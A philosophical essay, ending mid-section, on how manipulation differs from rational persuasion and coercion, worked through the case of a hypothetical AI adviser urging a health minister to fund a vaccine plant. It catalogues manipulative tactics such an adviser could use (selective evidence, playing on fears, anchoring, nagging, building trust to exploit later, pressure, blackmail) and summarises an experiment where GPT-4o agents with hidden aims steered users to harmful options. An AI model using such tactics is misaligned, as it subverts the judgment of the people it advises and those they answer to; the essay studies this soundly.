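# Rational persuasion and manipulation when AI systems advise decision-makers

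## What separates persuasion, manipulation and coercion

Rational persuasion, manipulation and coercion are ways of getting a person to believe or do something she otherwise would not. Philosophers, lawyers and medical ethicists distinguish them because the difference affects consent and blame. For example, a patient consents to an operation if she agrees after her surgeon has explained it, but not if she agrees at gunpoint. Manipulation is by far the hardest of the three to define, and it matters most when an AI system advises someone in high office, because such a system mostly works by talking to her.

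Rational persuasion means changing someone's mind by giving reasons and evidence that she can weigh and reject. A mechanic who thinks a driver needs new brake pads takes off the wheel, shows her how thin the pads are and explains how that affects her stopping distance in the rain. She can look for herself, ask another garage, or drive off on the old pads. This is rational persuasion because it can fail if she finds the reasons weak. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a paper on testing AI models, rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's own scrutiny.

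Coercion means getting someone to act by force or by a threat she cannot reasonably resist, as when a robber says "Your money or your life". Kiener's *Coercion* distinguishes physical coercion, which moves or confines a body, from volitional coercion, which arranges things so that the victim must act to avoid harm. Many theorists hold that threats can coerce but offers cannot. An employer who offers to pay for work, for example, leaves the applicant no worse off if he declines. But "worse off" is relative to a baseline, which people can dispute. Robert Nozick, whose 1969 article still shapes the debate, imagined an owner who beats his slave every morning and one day promises not to if the slave performs some task. This is an offer if the baseline is what usually happens, but a threat if the baseline is what the slave is owed. Nozick used the baseline that the recipient prefers, which makes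 it a threat.

Manipulation is influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and that works against the target's use of reasons. For example, a husband wants his wife to cancel a weekend with her friends. He keeps sighing about how lonely he will be, though he expects to enjoy himself, until she feels guilty enough to stay. He has not threatened her, and her guilt does not fit the facts. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) lists domestic guilt trips like this one alongside smears by innuendo and the redrawing of electoral districts. Accounts disagree about how manipulation works against the target's use of reasons. Some point to influence that bypasses reasoning or stays hidden, and others to trickery or pressure.

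### Why manipulation is not whatever is left over

Without the clause about reasons, the definition of manipulation becomes any influence that is neither persuasion nor coercion. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, treats this formula as a slogan that only describes what manipulation is not, and attributes its appeal to the variety of things people call manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives an example in which Irving has failed to argue Tonya into doing what he wants and is unwilling to force her. He might charm her, exaggerate the advantages, nag, sulk, convince her that her friends will scorn her, or make her doubt her own judgment so that she relies on his. It is hard to see what these tactics have in common other than being neither persuasion nor coercion.

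The leftover category is far too broad. Cohen's counterexamples are a customer who smiles at the clerk and an applicant who dresses smartly for a job interview. Both are trying to influence someone without offering an argument, and dressing well for one interview is poor evidence of how someone will do the job. The category also includes graphic pictures of what smoking does, shown to people who already know the facts, and many appeals to the Golden Rule, which ask a person to imagine being on the receiving end. An ordinary job offer arguably belongs here too, since the employer is adding a reason to take the job rather than pointing to an existing one.

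A defender of the leftover definition could accept all this and reply that much manipulation is harmless. That position is consistent, but it doesn't explain what separates the smile from the guilt trip, which a definition was supposed to help with. The defender cannot comfortably keep the broad definition and also hold that manipulation is always wrong. Together, those two claims would make even a courteous tone of voice wrong, because they imply that no influence except rational persuasion is ever legitimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls that implication radical, and few people would accept it.

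The definition may also miss some cases of manipulation. Cohen's list of manipulations includes offering plausible arguments that the manipulator does not accept. Suppose a lobbyist tells an official that a project will create jobs in her district. The claim is true and she can check it, but the lobbyist privately thinks it irrelevant. Under the leftover definition, this is not manipulation, because the official has received a reason she can weigh. Many people would hesitate to agree. This is a weaker objection than the smile and the suit, because one can reply that an argument's merits don't depend on who offers it, but it still suggests that the boundary with persuasion is unclear on both sides.

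People can also get their way by changing someone's circumstances instead of their mind. Noggle takes his example from the philosopher Joel Rudinow. A man named Smith wants a bed in a psychiatric clinic, and the admitting officer refuses him. Smith announces that he will climb the water tower and make a scene. Half an hour later he is back with a police escort, and the clinic admits him. The police now believe something false about Smith, while the admitting officer knows what Smith is doing but no longer has a workable way to refuse. Noggle calls the manipulation of the police psychological and that of the officer situational. A committee chair who arranges the order of votes to get the result she wants is also using situational manipulation. An AI system that drafted a politician's agenda could do the same, but an adviser that only talks has to influence its listener's mind.

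### Two questions

Much of the confusion about manipulation comes from treating two questions as one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes the identification question (which influences are manipulative?) from the evaluation question (when is manipulation wrong, and why?).

*Online manipulation* (Jongepier and Klenk, 2022) sets out the philosopher Allen Wood's objection to defining manipulation as wrongful influence in an attempt to answer both questions at once. When someone asks what is wrong with social media, "it manipulates its users" is an informative answer. If "manipulates" simply meant "influences wrongly", the answer would tell the questioner almost nothing new. Wood also describes a politician who silences a heckler by skilful manipulation when he could have called security to remove the man. Many people would applaud the politician, which is hard to reconcile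 with the view that manipulation is wrong by definition.

A fair reply to the heckler case is that manipulating him may be a pro tanto wrong, meaning a wrong that stronger considerations can outweigh. On this reading, the audience applauds because using the bouncers would have been worse. The reply does not answer Wood's point about explanation, which seems the stronger of the two. It is better to describe what an influence does to a person's thinking before asking whether anyone should object to it. The two answers will still affect each other. If manipulation closely resembles deception, the reasons against deceiving people will also apply to it, but if it includes every friendly smile, there will be little to object to.

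*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, by contrast, uses "manipulation" and "harmful manipulation" interchangeably. This is a reasonable shortcut for people who build tests of AI models, since they want to measure something bad. It works less well when a questionable method might lead to a good result.

### The minister and the vaccine plant

Imagine a health minister who must decide by Friday whether to spend 400 million on a standby vaccine plant, a factory that would be ready to produce doses quickly if an epidemic came. She is what this subject calls a decision-maker, a person whose office lets her decide for others. Her AI adviser has good grounds for thinking that she should approve the plant. She is inclined to refuse. The adviser could do any of the following:

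- give her all the evidence, including whatever counts against the plant
- pick the studies that favour it
- run a simulation of an epidemic with and without the plant, and let her watch the results
- show her photographs of an outbreak
- speak of the deaths that would follow a refusal instead of the lives that approval would save, when the numbers are the same
- wait to raise the matter until she has visited a hospital
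- play on what it knows of her fears

Giving her all the evidence is rational persuasion on almost any account, provided she has time to take it in. Playing on her fears looks like manipulation, and closely resembles Irving's tactic of finding something Tonya fears and heightening that fear until she changes her mind. Most of the argument is about the ordinary options in between, such as choosing wording and timing, which human officials do all the time.

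The leftover definition handles this list badly. It puts the photographs and the hospital visit in the same class as the attack on her fears, because none of them is an argument. It may also fail to count the selected studies as manipulation, since each one is genuine evidence that she can read and reject. Yet a minister who sees only the favourable half of the literature may end up with a false idea of the whole, and she may be less likely to notice this than to notice the effect of a photograph.

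Two features make this case harder than the guilt trip. The adviser's conclusion is well supported, so nobody can object to its methods simply on the grounds that it was steering her toward a mistake. The consequences also fall mainly on other people. If she refuses and an epidemic arrives, some of them may die for lack of a vaccine. If she approves because the adviser played on her fears, the public loses 400 million that she might have spent on something else, and her judgment, which her office exists to supply, played little part in the decision.

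Coercion is not on the list, though an adviser with access to the minister's private letters could coerce her by threatening to publish them. Kiener notes that on some views even a threat to do something legitimate, such as reporting a crime, can be coercive when it is tied to an unrelated demand. Blackmailing a minister is clearly coercion, and the interesting disagreements are about other cases.

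### Why AI makes the question pressing

Cohen traces the contrast between manipulation and rational persuasion back at least to Plato's distinction between dialectic and rhetoric, although the first philosophical papers on what manipulation means appeared only in the 1970s. Persuaders have now become more skilled. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found AI systems more persuasive in conversation than champion debaters and professional canvassers.

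Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, doubts that results like this will translate into great influence outside the laboratory, largely because it is so hard to get people's attention. This difficulty seriously limits a political campaign aimed at millions of strangers. It is less reassuring here, because the minister consults her adviser as part of her job, so it already has her attention.

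The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) provides the closest thing to an official vocabulary. It was written with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. The report defines manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal "without their full awareness or understanding". Rational persuasion uses honest and rational arguments, so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs. The glossary defines "persuasion" much more broadly, as any use of communication to change beliefs without force or coercion, including emotional appeals and appeals to authority. The report defines deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in pursuit of some goal.

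These definitions are serviceable but leave a lot open. Since "persuasion" in the glossary includes emotional appeals, the outbreak photographs count as persuasion, and they also count as manipulation if the minister does not understand how they are affecting her. Only the narrower term, rational persuasion, contrasts with manipulation. Because the definition of manipulation stresses awareness, an adviser that openly nagged her from Monday to Friday would not be manipulating her, although most people would count nagging as manipulation. In the same chapter, Bengio and colleagues also describe manipulation as changing people's beliefs or behaviour without their full awareness or *consent*. That wording might cover the nagging, because she was aware of it but never agreed to it.

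The word "full" is also a problem, because hardly anyone fully understands how another person's words affect them. Taken strictly, the definition would cover even an honest briefing that includes all the evidence. A looser reading needs a threshold, which the definition does not give.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. A survey covering many experiments with different measures can leave that question open, but this is harder for developers. Bengio and colleagues also point out in the same chapter that anyone who wants to monitor a model's outputs for manipulation has to define it first, and that measures against manipulation are likely to curtail some useful educational and emotional applications. For example, a rule broad enough to forbid playing on the minister's fears might also stop her adviser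 from showing her what an outbreak looks like.

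## Influence that bypasses reasoning or stays hidden

One way to define manipulation is as influence that bypasses the target's reasoning. The clearest case is subliminal advertising as people commonly imagine it. The words "Drink Coke" flash across a cinema screen too briefly for anyone to notice, and the audience buys Coke without considering whether to. Real subliminal messages are probably much weaker, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes. But if they did work that way, almost everyone would call them manipulation, because the viewers' judgment would play no part in what they did.

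Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, takes a purer case from a thought experiment by the philosopher Alfred Mele. A dean wants a professor named Beth to work harder, so he hires psychologists to brainwash her. Without giving her any reasons, they replace the values that held her back with more industrious ones.

Ordinary manipulation hardly ever bypasses reasoning completely. When the husband sighs until his wife cancels her weekend away, she thinks about what to do and decides to stay. The Stanford entry concedes that if manipulation must bypass reasoning completely, none of Irving's tactics against Tonya would count, since she keeps deliberating throughout. The health minister also deliberates about the vaccine plant, and an AI adviser that only talks to her has to work largely through her thinking about what it tells her. This strict reading is therefore much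 too lenient, since it would count none of the listed tactics as manipulation, not even playing on her fears.

### Hidden influence

A more promising reading is that manipulation escapes the target's conscious attention, even if it doesn't escape her thinking altogether. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives the most influential version. It defines manipulation as "hidden influence", which means influencing people "in a way they aren't consciously aware of" and "couldn't easily become aware of" if they tried to understand what was affecting their decision. The full definition adds that the influence must be intentional and must exploit the person's decision-making vulnerabilities. These include vulnerabilities that nearly everyone shares, such as the tendency to follow a crowd, and ones peculiar to one person, such as a particular fear.

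Lying is a special case on this account. Someone who wants his partner to clean the house might falsely tell her that her mother is coming to visit. She then makes a sensible decision based on a false belief. Susser and colleagues also use their definition to sort "nudges", which are changes to the setting of a choice that steer people without forcing them. A nutrition label is not manipulative, because it helps shoppers stop and think. Placing the salad at eye level in a cafeteria plausibly is manipulative, because it relies on a bias that diners don't notice, though Susser and colleagues add that it may still be justified.

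The philosopher Michael Klenk rejects this account, but in *(Online) manipulation: sometimes hidden, always careless* (2021) he explains well why people find it attractive. Suppose someone does what a manipulator wants and nothing about the influence was hidden from her. If she went along willingly, it is hard to say what was wrong with the influence. If she did not, it begins to look like coercion. Hiddenness avoids this dilemma because a person can act willingly without knowing what is moving her. It also separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which are both normally open (a robber needs his victim to know about the gun).

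Defining manipulation as hidden influence gives plausible verdicts on several of the adviser's tactics. If the adviser speaks of deaths rather than lives saved because it expects that wording to move the minister, she hears the words but probably doesn't notice how the choice affects her. Waiting until she has visited a hospital is hidden in much the same way. Showing her photographs of an outbreak is less hidden, since most adults know what such photographs are for and can allow for their effect. Picking only the favourable studies is hidden from a minister who doesn't know the literature, but one who used to be an epidemiologist might spot the gaps at once. The same briefing could therefore be manipulation for one politician and only a clumsy attempt at it for another.

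### Manipulation in plain sight

The main objection is that a lot of manipulation is not hidden. A teenager who nags his parents for a new phone does not hide what he wants or how he is trying to get it. An adolescent whose friends urge him to smoke can see the peer pressure, and the target of a guilt trip often knows what is going on.

Susser and colleagues reply that such cases are usually failed attempts at covert influence. Once the target sees what the other person is doing, she can take it into account like any other influence, so strictly speaking he has not manipulated her. We might still call him manipulative, because he keeps trying. This reply fits the husband fairly well, since he is hiding that he expects to enjoy the weekend alone, and his sighs would lose most of their effect if his wife knew. But the teenager's nagging succeeds because his parents notice it and want it to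 stop, so it is hard to see what he has tried and failed to conceal.

Other philosophers hold that manipulators hide their intentions rather than the influence itself. The Stanford entry quotes Radim Belohrad, who says manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones, and Gregory Whitfield, who says they use methods that make their intentions obscure and deniable. These accounts fit flatterers and false friends, such as Iago in Shakespeare's *Othello*, who poses as Othello's friend while he sets out to ruin him. They don't fit the teenager, because his intention is as plain as his method and he could hardly deny it.

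Suppose the adviser openly nags the minister from Monday to Friday, adding nothing new each morning and telling her that it will go on until she signs. On Friday she signs to get some peace, although her reasons for refusing are as good as they were on Monday. Neither the hidden-influence account nor the hidden-intention account counts this as manipulation either, because she knew what the adviser was doing and why.

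Influence can't be called manipulative just because it is hidden, either. Klenk mentions a nurse who assists at an operation and affects the patient in ways he doesn't notice, but nobody would say that she manipulates him. Susser and colleagues can account for the nurse because their full definition also requires that the influence exploit a vulnerability. But then much of what makes influence manipulative seems to be that it exploits a weakness, although the slogan "hidden influence" mentions only the hiding.

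### Influence that is not rational

A still looser reading of the bypassing idea is that manipulation brings non-rational influences into a person's deliberation, whether or not she notices them. This covers nagging, but it also covers far too much. Graphic smoking warnings and a smart interview suit, which were already a problem for the leftover definition, work largely by non-rational means and yet seem innocent.

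The view that manipulation is hidden influence handles these two examples better. The smoker can see that the picture is there to put him off. An interviewer knows that applicants dress up, and if she wonders why she warmed to one of them, she can easily think of the suit. But this view is too narrow because it excludes the nag, whose influence is open. The view that condemns all non-rational influence is too broad because it condemns the applicant for dressing up. In the minister's case, it would forbid showing her the photographs as well as playing on her fears.

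One could defend the broad reading by widening the idea of reason so that some emotional appeals count as rational persuasion. This has considerable merit, since fear can be a sensible response to the prospect of an epidemic. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry objects, we would then need to know *which* emotional appeals are manipulative, and that is close to the question the account was supposed to answer.

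### The candidate who quotes Scripture

All the readings so far share the assumption that engaging someone's reason is the opposite of manipulating her. Gorin argues against this with the case of Jones, a US presidential candidate who needs the votes of religious conservatives. Jones regularly invokes Scripture when arguing publicly for his policies, although he is very sceptical about the existence of God and the truth of the Bible. Some of his listeners conclude that he is like them and vote for him for that reason.

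Jones has plausibly manipulated these voters, but he has certainly not bypassed their reasoning. For his plan to work, they have to hear the quotations, infer that he shares their faith, and treat the shared faith as a reason to support him. So an influence can work entirely through a person's reasoning and still be manipulative.

The case is a weaker objection to the hidden-influence account. Jones hides his disbelief, and Susser and colleagues count planting a false belief as a form of covert influence. He also arguably subverts the voters' reasoning without bypassing it, since they would probably vote differently if they knew more about him.

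Another of Gorin's examples is harder to handle in this way. A man intends to tell a friend an enormous lie in two months' time. To make sure she will believe it, he spends the two months giving her sensible advice, sound arguments and true claims that she can easily check. Then he has to leave the country for good and never tells the lie. Gorin thinks that if she later read his journal, she could reasonably conclude that he had been manipulating her all along, although every argument he gave her was good.

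One could object that the arguments themselves were rational persuasion and only the plan behind them was manipulative. Even so, the example suggests that checking an adviser's arguments one at a time may not be enough to certify it. Suppose the minister's adviser gives her a year of excellent advice on hospital budgets so that she will have stopped checking its figures by the time the vaccine plant comes up. An auditor who examined any single briefing from that year would find nothing wrong with it.

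### Failing to track reasons

These difficulties have led several philosophers to drop the idea that manipulation bypasses reason but keep the idea that it is hostile to reason. In later work (2018), quoted in the Stanford entry, Gorin describes manipulation as "a process of influence that deliberately fails to track reasons". An influence tracks reasons if it would stop pushing toward a conclusion that the reasons did not support. A good doctor who recommends an operation would stop recommending it if the scan came back clear. A doctor paid per operation might give the same advice in the same words, but he would have found a reason to operate whatever the scan showed.

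This explains the case of Jones, who chooses his quotations for their effect on the audience and would not quote the Bible if he were courting atheists. It also explains the nagging case, since an adviser that repeats itself every morning until the minister gives in could wear her down just as well over a worthless project. The cigarette warning can count as non-manipulative on this account, provided that the health authority would withdraw the picture if smoking turned out to be safe.

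The Stanford entry sets two similar proposals beside Gorin's. Jason Hanna suggested in 2015 that at least some manipulation is the intentional use of non-rational means that make the target's deliberation worse. The last condition is useful because some non-rational means do not make deliberation worse. A smoker who knows the statistics but has never pictured the disease may think about his habit more clearly after seeing the photograph. But Jones offers his voters what looks to them like a reason, so it is doubtful that his means are non-rational.

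Massimo Renzo (2025) holds that a manipulator intentionally interferes with a person's efforts to respond adequately to her reasons, so that she either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. On this view, the manipulator uses the target's ability to reason rather than disabling it, which fits Jones well.

The three definitions can classify the same case differently. Gorin's 2014 paper mentions a doctor who words the options to steer a severely depressed patient toward the choice that matches her own considered judgment. Her depression makes it hard for her to act on that judgment. Gorin calls this manipulation, though he doesn't think it is even a pro tanto wrong. Hanna's condition seems to exclude it, because the wording makes up for a defect in the patient's deliberation. Renzo's definition may well include it, because the patient's choice, though right,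 is partly due to the doctor's wording.

The adviser has good grounds for recommending the plant, so if it plays on the minister's fears and she approves, she, like the patient, probably does what she has reason to do. Renzo's clause about wrong reasons still applies, because she approves out of a fear the adviser stirred up rather than because of the risk of an epidemic. Hanna would presumably agree, because the fear keeps the minister from considering other things she should, such as the cost.

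Gorin's definition is harder to apply because influence can fail to track reasons at two points. The adviser may track reasons when it chooses what to recommend. Had the evidence gone against the plant, it would have recommended refusal and left the minister's fears alone. But once the adviser has stirred up her fear, the fear doesn't track reasons, and it would push her toward approval just as hard if the plant were useless. Gorin's phrase "process of influence" could refer to the adviser's whole method or only to what happens in the minister's mind. A well-informed adviser could excuse its use of fear by saying that its recommendation was right, so the definition protects her only if it covers both the adviser's method and the effect on her thinking.

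### Which reasons count?

All three definitions mention reasons, but the Stanford entry objects that there are many kinds of reasons, such as objective and subjective, or moral and prudential. How the definitions apply depends heavily on whether they refer to the reasons the target accepts or the reasons that actually exist.

An example in Gorin's 2014 paper counts against judging influence only by the reasons the target accepts. Jacques believes in God, and he also believes that without God life would be meaningless and he would have no reason to go on living. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, gives him the best available arguments for atheism. Jacques thinks them over, accepts them and kills himself. Jacques reasoned correctly from his beliefs, so if only the reasons he accepted count, it is hard to find anything in his deliberation that James damaged. Counting the reasons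 there really are lets us say that James exploited a mistake, because losing one's faith is not a good reason to die.

Another of Gorin's candidates, Green, cares only about global warming but knows she can't win on it. She consults pollsters, adopts whatever other policies are popular, argues for them persuasively and wins. Gorin stipulates that these policies are also the right ones, so Green's voters did what they had good reason to do, yet she still seems to have manipulated them. This refutes the view that manipulation must lead people away from what the real reasons support. A definition in terms of tracking still fits the case, because Green was tracking what voters already accepted rather than what was true, and would have argued just as well for bad policies if they had polled better.

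Both examples suggest that the real reasons are what matter. But this answer is risky with an AI adviser, because the adviser will often be the one judging what the real reasons are. Suppose the minister gives great weight to an election promise not to borrow. The adviser thinks the promise is foolish, so it arranges the briefing so that the borrowing never comes up. If the promise really is foolish, the adviser can say it is helping her respond to the real reasons, but voters gave her the job of deciding how much that promise matters.

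A mixed answer seems better. On questions of fact, such as how likely an epidemic is or how fast the plant could produce doses, the actual evidence counts, not what the minister believes. On how to weigh lives against money and promises, her own judgment counts most. An adviser can argue with her about the weights but shouldn't work around them.

Even this needs a restriction for people who decide on behalf of others. Suppose the adviser points out that the plant would stand in a marginal constituency and help her party hold the seat. This is true, she can check it, and she cares about it a great deal. It is a prudential reason for her, but a poor reason for a health minister to spend 400 million of public money. If every reason she accepts counts, the adviser has persuaded her, but if only reasons that belong to her office count, it has just found something that moves her, much as Jones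 did.

### An experiment with hidden aims

Sabour and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested what happens when an AI adviser has an aim that its user doesn't know about. They randomly assigned 233 people to one of three advisers, all built on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The neutral agent had instructions to serve the user's interests. The manipulative agent's hidden aim was to steer the user toward a particular harmful option. The third agent had the same hidden aim and a list of established psychological tactics.

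Each participant worked through three imaginary situations. Some chose products to buy, such as a fitness tracker or a weight-loss medication, and others dealt with emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each situation had four options, one clearly best for the person described and three harmful in different ways. Among the harmful products, for instance, one probably didn't exist, one exceeded the budget and one locked the buyer into a subscription. Participants rated all four options out of ten, talked with the agent for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again.

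The hidden aim made a large difference. For purchases, the odds that a participant would rate the agent's secretly favoured option above the best one were 5.24 times as high with the plain manipulative agent as in the neutral group, and 7.96 times as high with the agent that also had the tactics. For emotional problems, the odds were 5.52 and 5.71 times as high. If 10% of a neutral group preferred the favoured option, multiplying the odds by 5.24 would raise that to about 37%.

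Sabour and colleagues found no clear evidence that the tactics made the agent more effective overall. They conclude that the main danger is the hidden objective itself rather than sophisticated technique, which would make manipulation harder to catch by looking for known tactics. But the researchers gave all three agents the participant's personality scores, and they told even the manipulative agent without the list of tactics to consider the weaknesses associated with those scores before replying. The comparison therefore shows that a list of tactics added little to an agent that was already looking for weaknesses.

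We also can't tell from the experiment how much of the effect came from hiding the agent's aim, because there was no comparison group whose agent announced at the start which option it was promoting. People in such a group might have discounted the advice, as they often discount a salesman's, or they might have followed it anyway. Sabour and colleagues suspect that the secrecy matters, because people expect advertisers to have a commercial motive and tend to assume that an assistant has none. They call their findings preliminary, since the choices were hypothetical and little was at stake. A minister with officials to consult and a real budget to defend might be harder to influence, but she might also have less time to examine the advice.

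The agents concealed their purpose, but participants could read every word of the conversation, so "hidden intention" describes the setup more exactly than "hidden influence". "Failure to track reasons" describes it better still, because the researchers' scoring scheme awarded the manipulative agents 100 points if the user chose the target option, 50 for another harmful option and nothing for the best one. This scoring gives an agent no incentive to stop promoting an option when it has no more reasons to offer.

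The minister would be in a similar position if the company that supplied her adviser also hoped to build the vaccine plant and had directed the adviser to secure the contract. Under both accounts, that arrangement is wrong even if every sentence in the briefing is true. The accounts differ on an adviser that has no such stake, tells her openly that it favours the plant, and then wears her down. That adviser hides nothing, but by Friday its influence no longer depends on whether she should build the plant.

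## Trickery, pressure and the manipulator's state of mind

Most people would call it manipulation to get a minister's signature by misleading her or by wearing her down, though the two methods are very different. Philosophers who think of manipulation as trickery model it on deception, while those who think of it as pressure model it on coercion. Each account has trouble explaining the other's best examples. Philosophers also disagree about how much manipulation depends on the manipulator's beliefs or intentions, which matters a great deal if the manipulator is a machine.

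### Trickery

Jongepier and Klenk, in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, call Iago's treatment of Othello a paradigmatic case of manipulation. Iago wants Othello to believe that his wife Desdemona is unfaithful, so he plants a handkerchief, Othello's gift to her, in the luggage of one of Othello's close confidants. Othello concludes that she is unfaithful and kills her. As well as giving Othello a false belief, Iago fills him with suspicions that the evidence doesn't warrant and with a rage that Desdemona has done nothing to deserve.

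In a 1996 account quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Robert Noggle holds that there are norms or ideals for beliefs, desires and emotions, and that to manipulate someone is to try to make her beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters less to the choice at hand. On this view, lying is one kind of manipulation among several.

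In Claudia Mills's 1995 version, a manipulator offers bad reasons disguised as good ones, knowing that they are bad. Anne Barnhill's 2014 version adds that the target falls short of ideals for belief, desire or emotion in ways that are typically against her own interest. This addition fits badly when the target decides on behalf of others. If an adviser tricks the health minister into approving a useless vaccine plant, the public loses 400 million, but the minister may lose nothing.

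The trickery account has a clear advantage over the view that all non-rational influence is manipulation. As Cohen points out, it lets Noggle ask whether the influencer is trying to improve or degrade the other person's position to decide. Someone who highlights the main points of a long text helps the reader without offering an argument. Similarly, an adviser could show the minister a photograph to help her grasp a risk she had known only as a number.

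### Who decides what is faulty?

To say that Iago gives Othello faulty beliefs, we need a standard for what counts as faulty. Noggle and Mills use the manipulator's own standard. On their view, Iago is a manipulator because he tries to give Othello beliefs that Iago himself thinks are false. Jason Hanna and Cass Sunstein prefer an objective standard, on which the belief or reason must actually be faulty. Barnhill suggests that we use the word "manipulation" inconsistently on this point.

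Judging manipulation by the manipulator's own standard makes it resemble lying, since whether someone is lying depends on what they believe, not on what is true. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* lists this parallel as an attraction of Noggle's definition because it may explain why manipulation is a pro tanto wrong.

The two standards differ on an adviser that is sincere but mistaken. Suppose the adviser misreads some data and puts the chance of an epidemic in the next ten years at 40%, when a competent reading would give 5%. It reports the 40% to the minister and shows its working, and she is alarmed and approves the plant. The adviser has made an honest mistake by the manipulator's standard, but by the objective standard it has given her a false belief and more fear than the danger warrants. If that were enough for manipulation, every forecaster who got something badly wrong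 would be manipulating his clients, which is implausible. A defender of the objective standard therefore needs a further condition, such as Hanna's requirement that the means be non-rational.

Judging influence by the manipulator's own standard is too lenient on fanatics. An AI adviser's training might leave it treating terror as the right response to any risk of an epidemic, however small. If it frightened the minister until she couldn't sleep, it would be improving her emotions by its own standard. A human zealot who terrifies his followers for what he takes to be excellent reasons has the same excuse. The problem is worse with an AI system because the developer may have produced its standard by accident and may have no easy way of finding out what it is.

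In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk describes a case in which Kelly wants Bart to vote for Joe Biden. Klenk stipulates that ample evidence supports this choice, but Bart trusts only sources that favour Donald Trump. Kelly therefore persuades him by appealing to his enthusiasm for donkeys, the Democratic Party's emblem. The trickery account counts this as manipulation because Kelly knows that Bart now holds his belief on bad grounds, but Klenk is unsure that it is.

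The case is clearer when the target is a minister. She has to defend her decision to a parliament and perhaps to an inquiry, so other people depend on her reasons as well as her conclusion. If an adviser found that she wouldn't trust epidemiologists, and won her over by associating the plant with her favourite football club, it would leave her with a decision she couldn't explain.

It seems best to keep both standards for different purposes. The manipulator's standard is better for assigning blame, since an honest error is not a trick. The objective standard protects the minister better, because her officials can check a briefing against the evidence without first working out what the adviser believed. The two can also be used together. If the adviser used 5% in its own calculations but told the minister 40%, that would be strong evidence of trickery, whereas the same wrong figure in both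 places would look like a mistake.

### Pressure

Some manipulation involves no trickery. In Klenk's example, Mark, a horrible cook, tells his wife Carola that he will hurt himself unless she eats the lunch he has made. Mark need not be trying to give her a false belief or an unsuitable emotion. If he means what he says, her alarm is appropriate. Similarly, the nagging adviser may pressure the minister all week while saying only true things.

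The best-known account of manipulation as pressure comes from a 1986 book on informed consent by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry quotes their case of a patient who needs a drug and whose doctor makes clear that she will be upset if he doesn't take it. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best course, but her displeasure intimidates him, and he agrees because he thinks it will improve their relationship. Refusing would be awkward but not overwhelmingly difficult. Faden, Beauchamp and King place such cases between rational persuasion and coercion.

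On this view, pressure means making refusal worse for the person without going as far as coercion. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver hold that pressure becomes coercion when the incentives are so strong that no one could reasonably expect a rational person to resist them.

An AI adviser can't easily apply pressure the way the doctor does, because a minister may not care whether software is upset with her. But she depends on it for her work, and it could become slow or curt each time she refuses its advice. It could also tell her that it is recording her refusal. This reminds her of a fact if the office records every decision, but if the adviser starts keeping a record only when she disagrees, it has created a new consequence to pressure her.

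Cohen has two objections to ranking influences by the amount of pressure. First, many manipulations involve no pressure, such as mentioning an option first because people tend to choose whatever comes first. Second, when there is pressure, its strength doesn't reliably separate manipulation from coercion. Cohen imagines a gang member who threatens to beat you up unless you hand over your shoes, and a rich man who offers you a million dollars for them. The offer may well be harder to resist than the threat, but we still call the threat coercion and the offer, at worst, manipulation.

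The first objection matters little if pressure is only one form of manipulation, and the Stanford entry notes that most of the philosophers who discuss pressure claim only that it is one form. The second objection is more serious. It suggests that we judge what kind of burden someone is imposing and whether they have any right to impose it, as well as how heavy it is.

### Playing on a weakness

Joel Rudinow, whose story of the man who wanted a psychiatric bed came up earlier, tried in 1978 to cover both kinds of case. He first said that people manipulate by deception, by pressure, or by playing on a supposed weakness. He then decided that pressure is manipulative only when the manipulator aims it at a supposed weakness that will leave the target unable to resist. His final definition therefore has two parts, deception and playing on a supposed weakness.

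This explains why the doctor's displeasure is manipulative if she is counting on the patient's timidity, but not if she is just bad-tempered and hates to see people go untreated. It also means that using a known bias can be manipulative. One such bias is anchoring, in which people's estimates tend to drift toward the first number they hear. If the adviser opens with a 900 million version of the plant that it doesn't want, so that 400 million will sound modest, it is playing on a weakness even though both figures are genuine. The weakness can be one that nearly everyone shares with the minister, and an adviser trained on a large psychological literature would know of dozens.

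The word "supposed" makes the test depend on what the manipulator relies on, so an adviser that uses anchoring on a minister is still trying to manipulate her, even if she turns out to be immune to it. An adviser that mentions the larger plant because she asked about it is not relying on her weakness, although the number may affect her just as much.

It is hard to say what counts as a weakness. Noggle thinks it is a mistake to choose a salad because it is at eye level, but Cohen replies that people with limited attention have to favour what is in front of them, especially on a short lunch break. Manipulators can also exploit good qualities. Cohen describes a shrewd beggar who follows a family into an expensive chocolate shop and asks the father for money in front of his children. The father gives because he believes in charity and wants to set an example. He has acted on his own values, but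 the beggar has still manoeuvred him. An adviser could use a minister's sense of duty in the same way, though it would be odd to call a sense of duty a weakness.

Rudinow's definition also doesn't explain why deception and playing on a weakness both count as manipulation. Patricia Greenspan has suggested that manipulation is a hybrid of deception and coercion, and many real cases do mix the two. For example, a teenager's friends may exaggerate how much everyone will despise him if he doesn't smoke. But some manipulation involves only deception, like Iago's use of the handkerchief to mislead Othello, or only pressure, like honest nagging.

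### Is all manipulation a kind of mistake?

In his 2025 book, *Manipulation*, Noggle argues that every ordinary form of manipulation works by inducing a mistake. Trickery produces a faulty state of mind, while pressure produces weakness of will, or akrasia, in which a person chooses what they judge to be the worse option because it is easier at that moment.

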